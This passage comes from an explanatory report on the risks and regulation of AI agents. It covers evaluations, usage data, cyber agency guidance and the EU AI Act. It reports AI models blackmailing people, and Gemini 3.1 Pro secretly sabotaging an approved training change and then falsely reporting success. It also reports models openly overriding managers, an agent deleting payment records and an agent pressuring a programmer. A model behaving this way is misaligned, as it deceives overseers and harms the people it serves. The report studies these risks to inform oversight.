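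Anthropic accepted that the exact scenarios were unlikely and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Its researchers had closed off the alternatives so they could measure one kind of misbehaviour and compare it across models. They argued that similar conflicts would become more likely as companies deployed more agents for more purposes. This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of whether the behaviour is possible, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how common it would be.

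Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Anthropic infers that its main results might understate the danger. But going by the same figures, blackmail occurred in at most 30% of all the runs with this question, far less than without it, so raising the possibility of a test seems to have made the model behave better.

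### What later models did

The newest models do much better in the original scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier*, a test of 22 models from nine developers, concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have largely fixed the problem in models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Some of that improvement may come from models recognising a well-known test. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a later version of these scenarios. The model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

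Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for new scenarios. In one, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on another model. Its manager restricts its right to post objections and schedules the experiment anyway. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the training run would finish normally without making the approved change. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the manager asked directly.

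Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models hid none in 200 runs, although many of them openly blocked or changed the experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs. An agent that openly overrides its manager is still disobedient, but the manager knows about the change and can reverse it.

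Twenty runs per model can't rule out rare sabotage. A model that sabotaged 5% of such experiments would have a 36% chance of sabotaging none in 20 runs. The researchers also searched mainly for scenarios in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved, so the results are a poor basis for ranking developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model.

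In another scenario, an agent helped a user do harm in small steps. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. It sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, explained away a discrepancy and deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, the same model warned the investors after the founder told it to stop. A chatbot could have drafted the same letters, but the founder would have had to send them and delete the record himself.

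Lynch and colleagues also cite a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. This makes the objection that the scenarios are contrived less convincing than it was in 2025.

### War games with nuclear weapons

War games test the same tendencies with higher simulated stakes. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers.

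The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score of up to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more severe.

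Each model commanded a side 14 times, including both sides of one game against itself. The following counts, which correspond to Payne's percentages, show how many times each model reached each level.

| Level | Score | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts and other signals | 125 or more | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use | 450 or more | 12 | 11 | 9 |
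| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 850 or more | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it only because accidents escalated two slightly less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. This figure may be too high, because it counts any action scoring 450 or more as use. The action at 850 is a threat, so a model that jumped straight to it would be counted without having fired a nuclear weapon.

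The most useful finding for safety testing is that GPT-5.2 acted far less cautiously in games with a deadline. Its highest action typically scored 900 in those games, compared with 175 in games without one. It also won 75% of the games with a deadline, after losing every game without one to the other models. Tests without deadlines would therefore have made it look cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the change.

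The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules therefore gave a model trying to win good reason to use nuclear weapons, but no comparable reason to protect civilians. One leader's character profile also included a high tolerance for risk. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. This supports the comparison between models, but it does not rule out that the rules and profiles raised the overall level of violence.

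No people played the game, so we can't tell from it whether they would have been more restrained. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence, and notes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

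The games do not show that acting made the models more aggressive, because Payne never asked them to advise a human leader for comparison. A general could read the same outputs as recommendations, but whether that would be much safer depends on how closely the general examined them, as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship showed.

### Whether any study changes only the role

None of these studies changes only the model's role, from advising to acting, while holding the model, task and standard of judgement constant. Gupta and colleagues say their agent requests differed in wording as well as in access to connectors. Cartagena and Teixeira compare agents' words with their actions within runs, while Anthropic and Payne vary the situation rather than the role.

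In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) come closest to testing how moving from advice to action changes the risks. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same requests and rules at a simulated bank, as chatbots without a tool for transferring money and as agents with one. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. In one example, the chatbot refused to transfer $2,000, while the agent sent $1,000 twice.

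| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, able to pay | Mistral, text only | Mistral, able to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

These differences are large, but the columns measure different things. With the connector, a model broke the rules by attempting a prohibited transfer. Without it, no transfer was possible, so a model could break the rules only in what it wrote. The chatbot was also responding to an instruction it could not carry out, rather than advising a clerk who could make the payment. The study covers only two older models and one kind of task.

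A hospital could run a cleaner test with its heparin software. It would give the same model the same simulated patients, ask it to recommend a rate in half of the runs and to set the pump in the other half, and judge both rates by the same standard. Doctors would then review the recommendations. Let *p* be the share of wrong rates when the model advises, *q* the share when it acts, and *c* the doctors' catch rate. The agent would cause more errors than the reviewed adviser by a factor of

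*q* / (*p*(1 − *c*)) = (*q*/*p*) × 1/(1 − *c*)

The first part, *q*/*p*, measures how much the model's choices change when it can act. The second part measures the effect of losing the doctor's check. If Mistral's results on requests that required arithmetic were a fair comparison, *q*/*p* would be 57/18, or about 3.2. With the 34% catch rate from the CORA study, losing the check would multiply this by 1.5, so the agent would make about 4.8 times as many uncaught errors. For emergency requests, *q*/*p* would be 1, and the whole difference would come from losing the check.

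Without such a test, *q*/*p* is unknown, and for some models it could be below 1. The experiments are still good evidence against approving an agent based on its behaviour in chat. Before the hospital connects its heparin software to a real pump, it should test the version that sets the rate, including in situations where a bad dose would improve the agent's score.

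## What agents are allowed to do: evidence from their use

Simulations show how a model behaves once it can send a payment or set a pump, but not how many people give agents that kind of access or how closely they watch the agents afterwards. Some evidence on both comes from connectors that developers publish openly and from usage records that Anthropic has released about its own customers. Most of this evidence concerns writing software.

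### Counting 177,000 connectors

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that dates from November 2024. Developers package them in small programs called servers. A calendar server, for example, might contain one connector that reads appointments and another that deletes them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counted and sorted the public ones:

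1. A search of GitHub, where developers share code, and of Smithery, a registry of these servers, produced 73,338 candidates.
2. Stein removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were not real servers or did not clearly describe their connectors. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 connectors.
3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each connector as one that reads, analyses or acts. Fourteen experts each labelled 100 connectors and agreed with the model 81% of the time.
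4. Stein estimated usage from monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

| Type | Example | Share of published connectors | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Searches for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Analyses | Works through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
| Acts | Sends cryptocurrency | 36% | 65% |

Connectors that let agents take actions rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026. For servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the increase came from connectors that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

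The direction of this trend is more reliable than the percentages. Stein had download figures only for whole servers, and counted each download as one use of every connector inside. If one person downloads a browser server with 20 connectors that act, and another downloads a database server with five that read, actions make up 80% of the counted use. A few popular browser servers could account for much of the rise. An action can also be as minor as saving a file, and the data don't show whether the agent had to ask permission first.

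Stein estimated the stakes by matching connectors to occupations and using an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most connectors that act belonged to medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with far more of these connectors than would be expected from its stakes. In high-stakes occupations, the connectors usually handled the less critical tasks. Medical connectors, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

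A job title indicates only roughly how much harm a mistake can do. The deletion at PocketOS was systems administration work, so a measure based on job titles would probably rate it as medium-stakes.

The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, or about 8% of all the servers in the study. The total number of public connectors grew 36-fold over the same period, so servers that can make payments seem to have multiplied about as fast as everything else.

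Data on public connectors also omits most connectors that chatbot companies build into their products, and it would miss a hospital that used its own code to link its heparin software to a pump. A download shows that somebody installed a server, perhaps only to try it, but doesn't show whether an agent ever used it. Browser connectors are especially uninformative, because an agent can use the same one to read the news or to empty a bank account. As browser connectors become more popular, counting connectors will reveal less about what agents do.

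### How people supervise a coding agent

Connectors determine what an agent can reach, but not how often it has to stop and ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the latter, using sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of 998,481 connector calls by agents that other companies built on its models.

In the median turn, Claude Code worked alone for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest turns grew quickly. In early October 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026, one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. That figure then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Because the rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic infers that it came partly from users becoming more trusting and more ambitious.

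Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

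That is plausible, but the interruption figures support it less strongly than they appear to. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If the mix is the same for everyone, experienced users correct the agent in about 3% of turns and new users in under 2%. These rates are also per turn, so if experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long, they interrupt no more often per minute than new users do. New users also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval.

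Experienced users clearly do less checking before an action and probably more during it. The figures can't show whether they catch as many mistakes.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the model detects its own uncertainty, but PocketOS's agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test copy and didn't ask.

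Among the agents that other companies had built, the overall figures were reassuring:

- 80% of connector calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.
- 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, though Anthropic treats this as an upper limit.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is about 8,000 calls. If a person was involved in these as often as in other calls, more than 2,000 had no human involvement, though the true number could be higher or lower. Human involvement was lower for complex work, at 67% of calls, than for the simplest work, at 87%.

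A language model made all these classifications, and it could not always tell a real action from a test. Agents trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic doesn't know whether any of the trades went through.

### What people approve when an agent asks

By August 2026 Anthropic had evidence that asking users to approve every action gives little protection. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself. To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

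The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). It reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

The testers stopped only six commands that the automated check would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% with the automated check alone to 89.6%. On this evidence, having a person approve every action adds almost nothing when software is also checking.

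For an agent that makes a serious error in 1% of its steps, the earlier formula for uncaught errors gives the following results at those catch rates.

| Who checks | Catch rate | Chance of an uncaught error in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 63% |
| Person approving each step | 13.6% | 58% |
| Automated check | 89% | 10% |

The testers may have been less careful than people are with their own work, because the code wasn't theirs and they knew they were in a study. Anthropic designed the automated check and benefits commercially if customers let its agent run for longer. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after improvements.

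The check is also designed to catch dangerous actions, such as the deletion at PocketOS, rather than faulty work. It would probably not block the Lovable agent's reversed login check, which looked like an ordinary edit.

In mid-August, Anthropic began replacing human approval with the automated check as the default for individual and small-team customers. Before then, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether, so the new default would mean more checking for those users.

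Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers' results suggest that this advice is weak unless reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. There is some evidence that people pay more attention to bigger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

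### What other developers disclose

Anthropic publishes more about its agent, Claude Code, than most developers do about theirs. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 widely used general-purpose agents, as they stood at the end of 2025, and asked the companies for corrections. Claude Code was the only agent with some information in all eight of the index's safety categories. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries in these categories were empty.

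| Information the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop the agent, although it runs on its own | 4 |

The four agents in the last row were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer can stop one misbehaving agent only by stopping all of them. Knight Capital's staff faced a similar choice in 2012, when shutting down the faulty program would also have interrupted customers' orders.

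Developers often disclosed the least safety information about the agents that needed the least supervision. They gave no information in 66% of the safety categories for business agents and 60% for browser agents, compared with 44% for agents that work through a chat window. Some browser agents gave users no easy way to step in once the agent had started, and business agents often ran with nobody present whenever an email arrived or a record changed.

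An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing, but an unpublished test is of little use to a hospital deciding whether to buy an agent. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents' safeguards themselves, and only four companies sent substantive comments. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, such as those made specifically for hospitals or trading firms.

### Why longer tasks are harder to review

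Agents can do increasingly long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. It bases task lengths on skilled people's attempts or its own estimates. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

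The 27 hours describe the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, and the figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changed, but that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

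Suppose that reviewing a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a skilled person would need to do it. A five-minute edit then takes 30 seconds to review, and a 27-hour job takes 2.7 hours. If the length of the longest jobs keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they would be ten times as long in a year, and each would take 27 hours to review. A reviewer who still spent 2.7 hours on each would be spending a tenth of the time needed.

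The figure of one tenth is invented, and it may be too low for long jobs. The reviewer has to reconstruct decisions that the agent made hours earlier, and work built on a wrong early assumption can still look consistent. Automated tests help only with what they cover. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. In the November tests, models were also weaker at tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations that models had designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

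A model that succeeds half the time is useful to a programmer who can test the result and try again, but it would be unacceptable for managing heparin on a hospital ward. High-stakes users would need a 99% horizon more than the 50% horizon that gets the attention. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. As a rough illustration, if the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. That figure is unreliable because real failures cluster in particular tasks.

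Work inside companies may also be harder for agents than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Whether people are leaving the loop

Gwern's essay predicted that agents would come to act without human review because review is costly and slow. In coding, people have largely stopped approving individual actions, for much the reason Gwern gave. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes, although this may be partly because the keenest programmers adopted it first.

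People have mostly stayed involved at the beginning and end of the job. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, agents work without approvals, sometimes overnight, and then give engineers a finished set of changes to review. Such a system is an agent inside its own workspace but still an adviser on the live product, because no change reaches customers until an engineer accepts it. This keeps most mistakes reversible, but it makes the final review more important, and that review gets harder as the jobs get longer.

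The data say much less about fields where a single error can be serious.

| | Coding | Medicine, finance and similar fields |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls by agents built on Anthropic's models | Nearly 50% | No more than a few per cent for any one field |
| Requests for permission that people approve | 97% | No comparable figure |
| Dangerous actions that people stop | 13.6%, in a test | No figure for agents; 34% of wrong answers for doctors using CORA |
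| Irreversible actions | 0.8% for all fields combined | Not given separately |

The limited evidence suggests that people in these fields are still involved in decisions. Only 2% of firms in the British financial survey had agents with broad autonomy, and Utah's doctors were still approving every prescription renewal after seven months.

It isn't clear that people in law, medicine or finance will come to trust agents as programmers have. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test, and that checking an agent's work in those fields may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust. But when checking takes more effort, employers also have more reason to cut it. A hospital where doctors spend an hour a day approving an agent's doses has more to gain from dropping approvals than one where they spend a minute.

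To see which of these effects is stronger, researchers would need to know how many payments, prescriptions or loan decisions agents complete without approval, and how that number changes. They can't get it from Stein's connector counts or from Anthropic's records, which often end before the bank or hospital acts on the agent's request. Banks and hospitals could probably work it out from their own records.

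## Rules for agents: guidance from six cyber agencies and the EU AI Act

An employer that lets an agent reject job applicants, or an electricity company that connects one to its network, has official guidance to consider and, in the EU, the AI Act. Six cyber security agencies wrote the guidance specifically for agents. EU lawmakers drafted most of the AI Act before agents were widely used, and the first proposal, in 2021, did not mention generative AI, according to the appliedAI Institute.

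### Five kinds of risk

ASD and five partners published their guidance on 1 May 2026. The partners were two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies define generative AI as AI that creates new content, usually for people to use or act on. Agentic AI connects such a model to other software so that it can reason, plan and act without human intervention. These definitions separate advisers from agents. A chatbot that recommends a heparin rate is generative, and it becomes agentic once it can set the pump. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five kinds.

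| Risk | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | Software checks a support agent's permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit them later |
| Behaviour | The agent does something its owner did not intend | A malicious insider asks an update agent to "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them |
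| Structure | A failure spreads between connected agents | One agent invents a fact and the others accept it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an error | Several agents approve a payment together, and each leaves only part of the record |

The categories overlap. The update agent behaved badly, but it could delete the logs only because someone had given it write access to the whole file system. An organisation can usually do more about privilege than about behaviour, because it sets the permissions itself but has little control over how a supplier trains the model.

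ASD and its partners illustrate privilege risk with a hypothetical agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers:

1. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions.
3. An attacker takes over a minor connector that the agent uses.
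4. Through this connector, the attacker sends the agent carefully written requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do, and no alert goes off.
5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its normal job, so the organisation is slow to notice.

Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for them. The organisation's best chance to limit the damage came at step 1, months before the attack. By step 5, even a careful auditor would see only valid approvals.

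### What the agencies recommend

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, would have protected PocketOS's live database. Computer security specialists have long applied this principle to people and programs, and the agencies now recommend it for agents too. They also want organisations to issue powerful credentials only when an agent needs them, check permissions at every request, and prevent agents from changing their own permissions.

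Least privilege helps less when the task requires a dangerous permission. A purchasing agent that has to pay suppliers can still pay the wrong one. The organisation could let the agent prepare payments and have a person release them.

The agencies recommend introducing agents in stages, with more access and autonomy at each stage and a return to closer supervision if something goes wrong. Utah's prescription pilot follows a similar plan but has fixed thresholds, whereas the agencies let each organisation set its own.

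They also recommend logging everything an agent does, including its connector calls and any changes to its permissions. An agent should not be able to edit the logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them. The agencies concede that agents' logs can be enormous and repetitive. An agent that makes one connector call every two seconds produces 43,200 entries a day, which would take a person 60 hours to read at five seconds each. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and the agencies recommend combining it with human review.

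The agencies want a person to approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records or resetting a system, before the agent takes it. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This addresses one of Feng and colleagues' worries about approval steps, that the system may fail to recognise a consequential action.

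The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and adding a person when the stakes are high. Extra agents may add less protection when they tend to make the same mistakes. If two agents each miss 20% of wrong payments and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.48, roughly what Ross and colleagues' figures imply for trading agents, both will miss about 12%. The person may not add much protection either, since the testers in Anthropic's study stopped few dangerous commands. The agencies recommend testing whether an agent can get past human review but set no minimum catch rate.

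### Low-risk tasks in high-risk places

The agencies open their guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Later in the introduction, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the first describes what organisations are doing and the second what they should do. Even a power station has some low-risk work, such as sorting requests to its IT help desk. But supporting a mission-critical capability is hard to describe as low-risk, and the agencies don't tell organisations that already use agents this way to stop. They also make recommendations for high-stakes actions, which nobody would need if everyone followed the advice.

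Low-risk tasks are also hard to identify in advance, because the possible damage depends on what the agent can reach. The attacker in the purchasing example got in through a connector that the agencies call low-risk. PocketOS's agent was doing routine work in a test copy. A help-desk agent at a power station is low-risk only if its account cannot reach the control systems.

In their conclusion, ASD and its partners recommend that organisations begin with low-risk tasks and put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices, testing methods and standards mature. That suggests the restriction to low-risk tasks is temporary, although they don't say what evidence would justify lifting it. Defence may not wait, as the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has had a strategy since January that covers the use of AI in strikes.

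The guidance is not binding, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law, although a court or an insurer might later ask why an organisation did so. The agencies describe it as general material rather than legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

### How the EU classifies AI by its purpose

The AI Act, in contrast, is binding. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with different parts taking effect at different times. It bans some uses of AI and imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk in either of two situations:

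1. It is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product requires an assessment by an outside body. Many medical devices fall into this group, and heparin software that controls a pump probably would too.
2. Its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. The list is in an appendix called Annex III.

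The intended purpose is the use that the provider, usually the developer, describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a purpose is on the list. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is therefore in the same category as an agent that rejects them by itself. Angene (2026) points out the same consequence for employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

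A provider can exempt a system on the list if it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work a person has finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. Interview-scheduling software is exempt, for example. Software that recommends a decision in a specific case does not count as preparatory, and software that profiles people is always high-risk.

In practice, therefore, the EU draws its main line between tools and advisers. American regulators draw theirs in different places. The FDA exempts some advice that a doctor can check, the Pentagon reserves its senior review mainly for weapons that select their own targets, and the SEC requires automatic limits on trading whether a person or a program places the orders. The trials of doctors with AI advice support the EU's choice, because the doctors made the final decision but often missed the software's mistakes.

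### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, as INNOQ's *Article 14* sets out. According to the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal, the people responsible for oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

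- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Making people aware of automation bias, which few laws mention by name, is a weak remedy. Faulty advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a recruiter must review 30 or 300 applications that day.

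Chains of actions are also hard for people to check. Suppose an agent handles each job application in five actions: it reads the CV, searches for the applicant online, gives a score, updates a database and sends an email. If each application takes 20 seconds, the agent will finish 1,000 applications, or 5,000 actions, in about five and a half hours. A recruiter who spent ten seconds checking each action would need about 14 hours.

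If the recruiter watched only the scores, they would miss errors in the online search, such as the agent finding a different person with the same name. The recruiter could press a stop button at any time, but would need a reason to do so. It is also unclear what a safe state would be halfway through, when 400 people have received rejections and the agent has not yet read the other 600 applications.

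### Why general-purpose agents fit awkwardly

A provider has to decide whether its system is high-risk before putting it on the market, but users choose a general-purpose agent's tasks afterwards. An agent that can operate a web browser can both book train tickets and screen job applicants.

The European Commission proposes to treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggests them. DLA Piper (2026) says this in effect creates a presumption that such systems are high-risk, and warns that the requirement may be hard to meet because many providers openly promote their products for recruitment or legal research.

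If the provider does exclude hiring, responsibility can move to the customer, because a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. A small firm that tells its office agent to "deal with these applications" might become responsible for the design and documentation of a system it did not build and cannot inspect. This rule would discourage careless use, but the firm could not do much of what the Act requires of a provider.

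Classifying agents by purpose can also miss those that are dangerous because of their permissions. PocketOS's agent was maintaining software for car-rental firms, a use that does not appear to be on the Annex III list, so the Act probably would not have treated it as high-risk. The agencies' guidance on least privilege would have applied to it directly. But that guidance is about agents, so it would not have covered the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

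### The case that the Act already covers agents

In September 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the AI Act would apply to agents and whether it planned a dedicated strategy for them (Bertuzzi (2025), in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*).

The best argument that the Act already covers agents is that someone who loses a job opportunity because of a bad score suffers the same harm whether software recommended the rejection or sent it. A law based on how a system is used applies to both cases, and lawmakers don't have to rewrite it whenever developers invent a new kind of system.

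The Act's wording supports this argument. It defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the existing definitions are sufficient, so the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents. A model's autonomy and use of connectors can also help determine whether it is classed as posing "systemic risk", which gives its developer additional duties.

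The draft guidelines also close a loophole. A company might split its hiring agent into a scheduler, a document reader and an email sender, each harmless on its own. If the linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the European Commission would assess them as a whole, and none of them would qualify for an exemption.

This argument is convincing on whether the Act applies to agents, though some doubt remains. The Commission writes only that an agent will "typically" count as an AI system, and MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that the Commission's views prompted questions about whether agents always do. There is good reason to think that nearly all agents will count, since the harness makes an agent more than a bare model. The argument is weaker on whether the duties are adequate, because a right to override a decision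 protects an applicant only if someone notices the mistake in time.

The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission also calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

### The dates now in force

Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). Duties for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as the heparin agent, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

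The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Companies that follow the official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Postponement is reasonable if companies can't tell how to comply, but agents will probably be doing much longer tasks by the time the hiring rules start.

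Some parts of the Act already apply to agents. Its bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content took effect in August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems.

The amendment also clarified who supervises agents. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise other companies that use these systems. If an employer bought a hiring agent from the company that developed the agent's model, the AI Office would generally supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the employer.

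### Singapore's framework for agents

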